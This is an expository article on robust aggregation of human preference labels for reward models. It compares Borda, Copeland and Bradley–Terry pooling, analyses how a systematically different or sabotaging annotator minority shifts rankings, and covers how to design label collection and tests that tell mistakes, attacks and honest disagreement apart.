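# Aggregating preference labels robustly when a minority of annotators is systematically different

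## Preference labels and the usual ways of pooling them

Preference aggregation combines many people's comparisons into a ranking of the items, a score for each item, or a rule for how a machine should behave. Voting theorists have studied it since the eighteenth century, and AI developers now use it to train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual methods work well when people broadly agree and differ only through random mistakes. Robust aggregation deals with the harder case where a minority differs from the rest in a consistent direction. Members of that minority may have misread the instructions, may want to spoil the result, or may hold different values.

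A preference label records that one person, the annotator, preferred one item to another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the officeholder can change, so the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The label records only that choice, not how strong the preference was or whether accuracy or the cautious tone decided it.

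People have long used preference labels to rank athletes and to scale psychological judgments. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer uses. On public leaderboards, people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt, and the pooled labels are used to rank the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses the labels to fit a reward model, a function that scores each response. The developer then trains the language model's policy, the possibly random rule by which it answers a prompt, to score well. Developers have recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). For OpenAI's InstructGPT, each annotator ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which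 yields 6 to 36 labels.

### Random error and systematic difference

According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF methods assume that one true reward function lies behind the labels and that people report it with some noise. If so, collecting more labels corrects for the noise. For example, if annotators each independently choose the better of two answers 55 percent of the time, a majority of a hundred labels will sometimes favor the worse answer, but a majority of ten thousand almost never will. If one annotator in five instead always chooses the worse answer, the better answer's expected share falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. The better answer still wins about one time in ten with a hundred labels but almost never with ten thousand, so collecting more labels makes the wrong result more likely.

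Statisticians describe this situation as a mixture. In the contamination model in Loh's lecture notes on robust statistics, the data follow the distribution (1 − ε)F₀ + εH, where F₀ is the distribution the analyst assumes and H can be any distribution. The contamination share, ε, is the fraction of annotators or labels that do not follow the assumed model. If F₀ has mean zero, the mixture's mean is ε times the mean of H. The sample average converges to that value, so collecting more data does not remove the error.

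"Contamination" is a loaded word for minority labels, which may reflect perfectly good opinions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' pooled labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

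The same researchers measured the effect of pooling on real labels. Half of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset reflect which answer is more helpful, and half reflect which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer on 3.7 percent of these prompts, the model trained only on helpfulness labels on 52.4 percent, and the model trained on both on 25.1 percent, which is close to the midpoint. No amount of additional data with the same mix of labels would have moved that rate to either extreme.

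### Three answers and a hundred annotators

The same small example is used throughout. A hundred annotators compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Sixty-five of them rank A over B over C, and 35 rank B over C over A. So A beats both B and C by 65 to 35, and everyone prefers B to C.

One natural way to pool labels is to take a majority vote on each pair. An item that beats every other item in these votes is a Condorcet winner, and in the example this is A. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even when every annotator is individually consistent. The Copeland rule handles cycles by ranking items according to the number of pairwise majority votes they win. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none.

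The Borda score instead uses margins, averaging the share of annotators who prefer an item to each of its rivals. A scores 0.65, B scores (0.35 + 1)/2 = 0.675, and C scores 0.175, so B comes first. If the minority has share m, A scores 1 − m and B scores (1 + m)/2, which puts B ahead whenever m exceeds one third. Including C changes the winner from A to B, although no annotator prefers C to B, because the minority ranks A below both B and C and the Borda score counts both losses.

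*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a case with the same structure, with five people and three colours, and calls it counterintuitive that the colour three of them like best loses. One can also defend the result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that Borda favours broad acceptability over narrow majority support, and nobody in the example ranks B last. They also note the standard complaint that favouring compromise rewards blandness. Reasonable rules often disagree in this way. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 ballots over three candidates on which three well-known voting methods each elect a different candidate.

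### What a Bradley–Terry fit does

Most reward models rest on a formula that seems to involve no voting at all. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate playing strengths, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Each item x has a score r(x), and the chance that x beats y depends only on the difference:

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, the analyst chooses the scores that minimise the logistic loss, which is the sum over all labels of

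log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

With only two items, the fit follows the majority, but with three or more it may not. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives the standard result that the best difference in scores for two items is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share who prefer the first item. For A and B alone, that is log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 in A's favour.

Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. Suppose that every pair comes up equally often, that labels are unlimited, and that each item has a free score of its own. The loss is then proportional to

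L(r) = − Σ P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Differentiating with respect to r(x) gives the sum, over every rival y, of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y). In words, this is the number of contests the model expects x to win, minus the number x wins on average in the data. At the minimum the derivative is zero for every item, so expected wins equal actual wins. But an item's actual wins are just its Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals.

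We still need to show that more wins mean a higher score. If we add one half to each side of the equation, as though x had tied with itself, the expected wins of x become f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all items z, including x. The function f is the same for every item and increases with t, so x has a higher fitted score than y exactly when x has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a similar proof and trace the central identity back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the result to RLHF.

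In the running example, with C's score fixed at 0, the fit gives A about 1.51 and B about 1.59. The fitted model therefore predicts that B beats A 52 percent of the time, although 65 percent of annotators prefer A. Training enlarges the effect of the score gap of about 0.08. In the idealised optimum that Halpern and colleagues describe, the policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high reward. The gap multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 1.08 at β = 1 and about 48 at β = 50. According to *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, Borda still fails key axioms of social choice theory when training includes the usual penalty for straying from the original model.

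The equivalence depends on conditions that often fail in practice. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that annotation pipelines oversample some kinds of response and that different pools of annotators label different pairs. Either can change the result. If nobody in the example compared B with C, the fit would put A first. A neural network also cannot score each response independently, because all its scores depend on the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are linear in fixed features and proves that the fit can then reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

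Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that shows when the Borda order is the one a developer should want. Suppose each annotator's utility for an item is the population average plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent across items and have the same distribution for each (with a mild condition on its shape), the fit orders items by average utility, so random error of this kind does not change the order. A systematic minority violates the independence assumption, since someone who puts A last tends to put B first.

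A synthetic test in the same paper shows how much the two orders can differ. Items have positions between 0 and 1, and an item's average utility equals its position. Below 0.8, everyone gets the same utility from an item. Above 0.8, half the population gets twice the average and the other half gets nothing. The fitted scores closely tracked the Borda scores, which place the top fifth of items by average utility near the middle of the ranking.

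### Taking the majority first

Suppose the developer holds a majority vote on each pair and fits the model to the winning labels only. Every P(x, y) becomes 1 or 0. The derivation above goes through as before, except that an item's actual wins are now the majority contests it has won, which is its Copeland score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this equivalence, and it follows that the fit puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. (In the running example the three majority labels agree perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart and has no finite minimum. A small penalty on large scores cures this and leaves the order alone.)

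So the same model, trained on labels from the same people, picks B if it receives all the labels and A if it receives only the majority label for each comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments take the majority first and discard the split as noise. This step is a choice of voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. A developer who wants Copeland can also build it into the training objective with a smooth loss that An and colleagues construct to approximate the Copeland count.

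Xiao and colleagues argue further that ordinary RLHF gets the benefit of the majority rule by accident. Budgets usually allow one annotator per comparison, and with a single label every P(x, y) is already 1 or 0. The theorem is correct, but it recovers the winner among the collected labels, which need not be the population's winner. In the running example, if a newly drawn annotator labels each pair, A wins both of its contests with probability 0.65 × 0.65, about 42 percent, and B wins both of its contests with probability 35 percent. In the remaining 23 percent of cases, the three labels form a cycle. A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it generalises across prompts on which people divide in the same way, the labels pool into shares of 65 and 35 again, which restores the Borda order.

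### How large a minority it takes

The standard measure of robustness is the breakdown point. *Breakdown value* (2009) describes it as the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can drive an estimator to arbitrarily bad or meaningless values. A single extreme value can move an average by any amount, so the average has a breakdown point close to zero in large samples, while the median's is about one half.

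The breakdown point is the smallest share of contaminated data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It needs adjusting for rankings, because a ranking of three items, for example, can only be wrong by a limited amount. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) adapts it to rankings with a breakdown function. As applied in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), the function gives the smallest contaminated share that can move the ranking by a chosen distance, measured as the number of pairs that change order.

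If all annotators truly rank A over B over C, but a share m of them deliberately answer to corrupt the result, pairwise majority keeps the right order until m passes one half. Borda fails just above one third. With n items, it fails just above 1/n, because each honest annotator puts the leader only one place ahead of the runner-up, while a saboteur can put the runner-up first and the leader last. For ten items, the threshold is about 10 percent.

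The comparison overstates the majority rule's robustness, though, because its figure of one half assumes that honest annotators are unanimous. If they split 55 to 45 on some pair, a hostile share of about 9 percent can reverse the result. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* reports similar fragility in simulations of networks that compute a ranking without a central server. With few participants, the honest signal is noisy, and a small contaminated share is enough to change the ranking under both Borda and Copeland.

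### Two readings of the same labels

Whether A or B should win depends on whether the 35 annotators in the minority are honest. If they are honest, we assume that, on a scale from 0 to 1, each majority annotator values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, while each minority annotator values B at 1, C at 0.4 and A at 0. If they are malicious, we assume that all hundred annotators have the majority's utilities and the 35 are lying.

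| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda score | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.175 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 1.51 | 1.59 | 0 |
| Average utility, honest reading | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Average utility, malicious reading | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the minority is honest, choosing A lowers average utility by 0.22, because each member of the majority gains 0.2 but each member of the minority loses everything. If the minority is lying, choosing B lowers everyone's utility by 0.2, so a rule that chooses B to protect the minority rewards sabotage.

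Borda can choose the option with the lower average utility even when the minority is honest. With these utilities, B has the higher average once the minority exceeds one sixth, but Borda does not switch to B until the minority exceeds one third. If the majority had valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.8, every label would be the same, but A would have the higher average even if the minority were honest. Comparisons don't record how strongly annotators prefer one option to another, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from them in general.

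In an intermediate case, the 35 might really like B best and A second, but rank A below C to hurt its chances. If they had reported truthfully, A would have won under Borda by 0.825 to 0.675. Their exaggeration makes B win instead.

The 300 labels would be the same in all of these cases. A developer who has only those labels must still choose between A and B, but the right rule depends on a fact about the 35 annotators that the labels do not contain.

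## Collecting labels so that differences between annotators can be seen

A developer can gather some of this missing information, but mostly only while collecting the labels. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. For example, if the number of annotators who firmly prefer B is not identifiable, no later method can recover it without an added assumption. So the first decision in robust aggregation is what to ask annotators and what to record about them.

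### When only an outside judgment will do

Some ambiguities remain even if every annotator labels everything. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a manager who asks workers to rate items. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, meaning that their ratings broadly follow the manager's own. The others may do anything, including collude. If α is below one half, there are enough unreliable workers to copy every reliable worker's ratings with the items permuted. The imitators agree with one another and make errors as often as the reliable workers do, so no one can tell from the ratings which group is reliable.

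The running example has this structure, because replacing A with B, B with C and C with A turns the majority's ranking, A over B over C, into the minority's, B over C over A. The two groups are equally coherent and differ only in size. A developer who is sure that most annotators are reliable can trust the larger group, but one who suspects that only 35 of the hundred are reliable cannot.

A trusted judgment from outside the pool breaks the tie if it compares A with either B or C, since both camps prefer B to C. The judge can be fallible. If the judge sides with the reliable camp on 80 percent of disputed comparisons, choosing the camp the judge sides with in most of eleven such comparisons gives the wrong camp about 1 percent of the time, however many annotators there are. Steinhardt and colleagues prove a more general result. To find the best fraction β of the items, with average quality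 at most ε below the true best on a scale from 0 to 1, the manager must rate on the order of 1/(βε²) items, ignoring logarithms. For the top tenth and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 times a constant. The number of ratings stays small because at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, so the manager chooses from a short list.

This procedure finds the annotators who agree with the judge, which is what a developer wants when the question has a correct answer. If the camps hold different values, the judge is just another voter, but one whose vote decides between them.

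### One comparison per annotator

Suppose everyone is honest and chooses between two answers, A and B. In one population, nobody cares which answer wins, and everyone picks at random. In another, half the people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. If each annotator gives one anonymous label, the developer sees 50 percent for A in both cases, and even a million labels would only measure that share more precisely. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any test for telling the two populations apart from such labels must be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

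The same problem arises when the split is uneven. At least three quite different populations would produce the 65 percent for A in the running example:

| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: everyone picks A 65 percent of the time | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Divided: 65 percent always pick A, 35 percent always pick B | 45.5% | 0% | 0% |
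| Mostly indifferent: 30 percent always pick A, 70 percent toss a coin | 45.5% | 35% | 70% |

In the mostly indifferent population nobody prefers B, so there is no minority to protect or to guard against.

Asking some annotators the same question twice distinguishes these populations. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, each annotator has an average answer m over many repetitions. The product of two answers from the same annotator averages E[m²], while the product of answers from two different annotators averages (E[m])². The difference is the variance of m across annotators, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement. Two answers differ with probability (1 − average product)/2, so the rate of disagreement between annotators exceeds the rate within annotators by half the persistent disagreement. In the table, this gap is zero for the wavering population,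 45.5 points for the divided one and 10.5 points for the mostly indifferent one. An option to abstain then directly measures how many people have no preference or refuse to state one.

The calculation requires an annotator's two answers to the same question to be independent, given that person's views. Someone who chooses at random, remembers the choice and repeats it will seem to hold a firm view, so it helps to space the repeats well apart.

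Precise estimates for a single question require many labels. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions with 512 anonymous labels each, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with an option to abstain. Only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably separated noise, persistent disagreement and hidden ties. With the margins used in the simulation, their worst-case guarantee requires far more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs for one question at 95 percent confidence. A developer can instead average the gap over many questions, which needs far fewer repeats per question but shows only the dataset's average level of persistent disagreement.

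### Two comparisons from the same person

A reward model has to cover many prompts and answers, so a developer would like to know the whole distribution of tastes in the population. Theorists often model an annotator's utility for an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's numerical features, where each annotator has their own weights.

If half the annotators have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β, every comparison splits 50–50 whatever β is, so the splits don't reveal even strong disagreement. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this example to prove that one binary comparison per annotator cannot identify the distribution of weights. They conclude that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient, however large the dataset, and recommend offering three answers instead.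 But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two binary comparisons per annotator identify the entire distribution.

The two results are compatible, because the impossibility proof covers only one comparison per annotator. Suppose each annotator in the two opposed camps labels the same two pairs of answers, and on each pair the camps favour opposite answers by a utility gap of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose their own camp's favourite 95 percent of the time. The labels on each pair still split 50–50. But an annotator who sides with one camp on one pair will side with the same camp on the other pair 91 percent of the time, against 50 percent if everyone were indifferent. The developer can see this only if the dataset records that the same person gave both labels.

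The general proof relies on the same idea. A single comparison shows what share of annotators have weights on one side of a dividing plane. Any part of the distribution that is unchanged when every weight changes sign adds equally to both sides, so single comparisons cannot detect it. The product of two answers from one annotator does not change when the weights change sign, so it reveals the missing part.

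Chidambaram and colleagues also consider many binary comparisons per annotator, and show that enough varied comparisons can recover an individual's weights, though the number needed grows with the number of features. Ge and colleagues need only two comparisons per annotator because they estimate how weights are distributed across the population, without estimating each person's weights.

Their theorem makes strong assumptions. Utilities must be linear in known features, every annotator's weight vector must have length one, and the developer must be able to find two answers that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space. The last requirement is hard to meet with a modern language model's embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. The theorem does allow random error in annotators' choices, in the form of Bradley–Terry noise.

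The length-one assumption also explains a second apparent conflict. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per annotator identifies the average weights, and therefore the answer with the highest average utility. Yet Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons cannot identify average utility in general, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this. Fixing the length rules out the possibility that some annotators have stronger preferences overall than others. Without that restriction, 65 percent support for A could come from a population in which everyone favours A by 0.62 units of utility, or from one in which 80 percent favour A by 1.47 and 20 percent favour B by 10, so that B has the higher average. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist whenever the chance of choosing an answer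 is a nonlinear function of the utility gap, as it is under Bradley–Terry.

### Three answers at once, or a graded answer

Offering annotators three answers to choose from can reveal opposed camps, even if each annotator chooses only once and anonymously. Suppose one camp values the answers at 3, 0 and −3, and the other at −3, 0 and 3. Under the three-way version of Bradley–Terry, only about 5 percent of annotators would choose the answer valued at 0, compared with a third if all annotators were indifferent.

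Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem for the general result. The theorem requires that extreme weights be rare enough, that the features of the answers vary freely around zero, and that an annotator's tastes be independent of the answers shown. The last condition is likely to fail when annotators write their own prompts.

The practical gain from three-way data was modest in their experiment. They simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one answer from each annotator. Their algorithm sorted the annotators into clusters and trained a model on each cluster. With three-way data, the best model for each of the opposed types predicted that type's choices with 58 percent accuracy, compared with 52 and 55 percent with two-way data. Models trained on the true types reached 76 and 77 percent. For the third type, two-way data did slightly better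 than three-way.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without using features. They assume that utilities for the items follow a joint normal distribution across the population. A systematic minority would show up in the covariances, which show what tastes go together, for example whether people who dislike A tend to like B. For three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same pairwise preference shares. Asking annotators to choose the best of three items identifies the means and covariances, once the analyst fixes a zero point and a scale. Because a normal distribution has a single peak, the model would represent two camps as a strong correlation and could not show that there are two.

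A full ranking shows which response an annotator prefers among any three, and it links several comparisons to that annotator. InstructGPT's annotators provided such rankings. A developer who splits rankings into separate, anonymous pairs loses both kinds of information.

Another option is to ask annotators how strong their preferences are. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded comparison per annotator, which records whether the preference exceeds a set threshold, is enough to identify the whole distribution for almost every threshold. They note that many datasets already collect preference strength. However, everyone has the same threshold in their model, whereas some people call every preference strong.

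### Response times

An annotator's response time may also indicate how strong the preference is. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. A stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster, so the person tends to choose sooner. If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, one person's average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by their average time equals the drift rate divided by the distance from the start to a boundary.

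Pooling many people's labels and taking the same ratio would give too much weight to those who decide slowly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an estimator that recovers the population's average preference without annotator identifiers, provided everyone has the same boundary, which the developer need not know. Earlier, *Time will tell* (2018) showed that response times can replace assumptions about how random utility is distributed. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, found that adding response times to choices improved predictions in an application that estimated how people discount the future.

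Standard preference datasets do not yet include response times, although logging them would take little effort. The assumption that all annotators share a decision boundary is the weak point for robust aggregation. If the minority reads in a second language, or is more careful, its longer response times will look like weaker preferences. A saboteur can also manipulate response times by choosing how long to wait before answering.

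### Shares of first choices

Some rules are designed to give each group influence in proportion to its size, which requires knowing how many people rank each answer first. Pairwise shares are often not enough to work out this number. Suppose half the annotators rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would for any ranking and its reverse, and nobody puts B first. If instead half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, the pairs still split 50–50, but half the annotators put B first.

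Pairwise data still limit how large an answer's share of first choices can be. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so this share cannot exceed the lowest share that prefers it in any pairwise comparison. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these upper bounds to build a rule that does not need the exact first-choice shares.

In the running example the bounds are 65 percent for A, 35 percent for B and zero for C. They add up to 100 percent, so if every annotator has a fixed ranking, the pairwise data determine the share that ranks each one first. This depends on everyone preferring B to C. If five members of the majority had put C above B, the bounds would be 65, 35 and 5, and the share ranking A first could lie anywhere from 60 to 65 percent. Asking each annotator for a favourite among the three would give the shares directly.

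### Designing the collection

The easiest improvement is to keep a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator. According to Ge and colleagues, datasets typically drop identifiers even when each person has labelled many comparisons. Keeping them takes almost no extra work and shows which labels came from the same person, which a developer must know to estimate anyone's reliability.

Identifiers are most useful when annotators label some of the same comparisons. If each annotator labels k comparisons drawn at random from m, two annotators share k²/m of them on average. With 100 labels each from a pool of 10,000, they share an average of one. Giving every annotator the same 20 comparisons ensures that any two share at least 20, and uses a fifth of each person's labels. This shared set should include questions on which people are likely to disagree, since in the example the comparison of B with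 C would show no difference between the camps. Steinhardt and colleagues don't use a shared set, but two of their workers will almost certainly have rated no item in common, so they have to look for structure across all the ratings at once.

Researchers can limit repeated questions to a small calibration set. The repeats show whether an annotator's disagreement persists, but an annotator who carefully sabotages the labels is as consistent as one who sincerely disagrees, so researchers studying annotator inconsistency need other evidence to tell them apart.

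Recording group membership, such as region or first language, lets the developer reweight the labels when the mix of annotators doesn't match the mix of users. If the 35 annotators in the minority all come from a region with 10 percent of the users, reweighting gives A a Borda score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.55, so A wins. If the region has half the users, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. But the developer has to choose the categories in advance, and Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the cultural and political factors behind preferences are hard to anticipate.

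Trusted judgments cost the most per label, so they are best saved for comparisons where the annotators have already disagreed. Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate items only after the workers have finished, which prevents colluding workers from answering honestly only on the items the manager will check.

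## Telling mistakes, attacks and honest disagreement apart

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can examine the annotators who repeatedly disagree with the majority. Their disagreement may come from carelessness, a misreading, an attack or an honest difference of opinion. Each calls for a different response, and no single test can distinguish all four. The table shows what to expect from each test.

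| Test | Careless | Misread the instructions | Coordinated attack | Honest minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats own answers | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Passes known-answer questions | Often fails | Fails some | Passes if careful | Yes |
| Dissenters agree with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dissent gathers on value-laden questions | Somewhat | Where the misreading matters | Wherever the attackers choose | Yes |
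| Dissent follows a known group | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Signs of copying | No | No | Often | No |

Carelessness is fairly easy to detect. The other three causes look alike on most of the tests, so it makes sense to remove careless answers first, using simple tests, and then study the remaining disagreement.

### Does the annotator give the same answer twice?

Someone who answers the same question differently on two occasions either has no firm view or wasn't paying attention. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many RLHF labels do not record real preferences. It recommends repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch the least consistent annotators. On 20 repeated comparisons, someone who tosses a coin has only a 2 percent chance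 of matching 15 or more of their earlier answers, while someone who is 90 percent consistent has about a 1 percent chance of matching fewer than 15.

People's consistency varies a lot with the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of model responses on five-point scales and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found far larger changes in PRISM, where one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. In their judgment, 25 involved no real opinion and 14 involved an opinion made up on the spot. Because they chose cases where the ratings differed, the 44 do not show how common such changes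 are.

Rewording a prompt can also change how the same person rates it. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons.

Dropping inconsistent annotators can shift the result in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of a measure of inconsistency, the less consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure,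 18.6 percent of prompts, matches the two combined, 28 out of about 150. So removing the less consistent half seems to have changed about 11 percent of the verdicts, and halving the pool at random would also have changed some verdicts near the threshold.

These annotators also may not have been unreliable, because the measure does not use repeated questions. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random. Someone who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones is therefore rated less consistent than someone who gives them all a 90. Some of the permissive annotators may have been drawing finer distinctions, in which case dropping them removes a real point of view.

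If a dataset has no repeats, a developer can look for votes that are unusual for the annotator who cast them. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats these votes as the most likely to be mistakes. This can catch isolated slips, but it will also flag sincere votes that depart from an annotator's usual view.

A more demanding test asks annotators to review their answers later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from the other in 500 pairs, and explain each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. They accepted 88.6 percent of their own explanations. Even so, 37.6 percent of the pairs had at least one label that was no longer supported by anyone who had given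 it. The annotators saw each other's explanations during the review, so some may have changed their minds because they were persuaded, not because they noticed a mistake.

### Does the annotator pass questions with known answers?

A known-answer question is one that every attentive person should answer the same way. The study with reversed pairs included some in which the two responses were identical. PRISM contains another kind, in which the model only repeated the user's prompt. One annotator scored such a reply 91 on one occasion and 50 on another. Failing several questions like these points to inattention or a misunderstood scale. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a related sign of random clicking, in which an annotator gives the same mix of answers whatever the correct answer is.

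Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. In the running example everyone prefers B to C, so all hundred annotators would pass a check based on that comparison, even if 35 of them were saboteurs. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

Checks on contested questions do damage. If the developer marks "A over B" as correct, the 35 who prefer B fail by definition, and the check only repeats the majority vote. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and describes workers in insecure jobs who, for fear of losing pay, give the answers that requesters seem to want. Under that pressure, a minority that fails contested checks will learn to hide its views, and the next batch of labels will show a false consensus.

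### Do the dissenters agree with each other?

Annotators who share a reason to dissent tend to do so on the same comparisons, whereas careless annotators tend to make different mistakes from one another. In the running example, the same 35 annotators reject A in favour of B and in favour of C. If 35 people had rejected A each time through independent mistakes, only about 12 would have done so both times.

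With more questions, a developer can group annotators by how often they agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages. They measured how much each pair of annotators agreed beyond chance on the items both had labelled, then clustered the annotators. Fifteen datasets had enough annotators to cluster. They trained a model on each cluster's labels and combined the models' predictions by vote, which beat a single model trained on majority labels in 11 of the 15.

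That result does not show that the clusters were camps with different views. The researchers fixed the number of clusters in advance, usually at three, so the algorithm would have returned that many groups even from a pool with no camps. They also scored every model against the majority label, so capturing a minority view accurately would not have improved a model's score. A developer can test for camps by forming clusters from half the questions and checking whether the members of each cluster still agree with each other on the other half.

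Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, looked for camps among annotators by reanalysing the VariErr data to find out what determined whether one annotator accepted another's label. They separated the difficulty of the item, the strictness of the judge, and any remaining tendency of particular pairs to accept each other's labels unusually often or rarely. On the model's log-odds scale, the standard deviations were 0.97 for items, 1.08 for judges and 0.48 for pairs. Chew and colleagues take the pair effect as a sign of shared interpretation. But the four annotators form only sixteen pairs, and in four of those a person is judging their own labels, which could account for part of the effect.

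Strong agreement among dissenters rules out only independent mistakes. A coordinated attack also produces agreement, and Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same training examples. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Each applies their reading consistently, so repeating questions will not reveal the difference. Asking a few people on each side to explain their choices might, and it takes little effort.

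### Does the disagreement gather on value-laden questions?

If people disagree because they hold different values, they should disagree more on topics where values matter. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 5,651 comparisons, each labelled by three experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts.

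*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 social-media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6 percent) they split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues argue that people draw the line between the two in different places, and that a majority vote turns this disagreement into false certainty. A model trained on the majority labels had an average confidence of 71 percent on the boundary posts it got wrong.

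But careless labelling could produce the same pattern. Small random errors would mostly move a label to a neighbouring category, and "offensive" has two neighbours, "normal" and "hateful". It would therefore have the most disagreement, as it does in the data, where annotators disagreed on 67.9 percent of offensive posts, 50.5 percent of hateful ones and 35.5 percent of normal ones.

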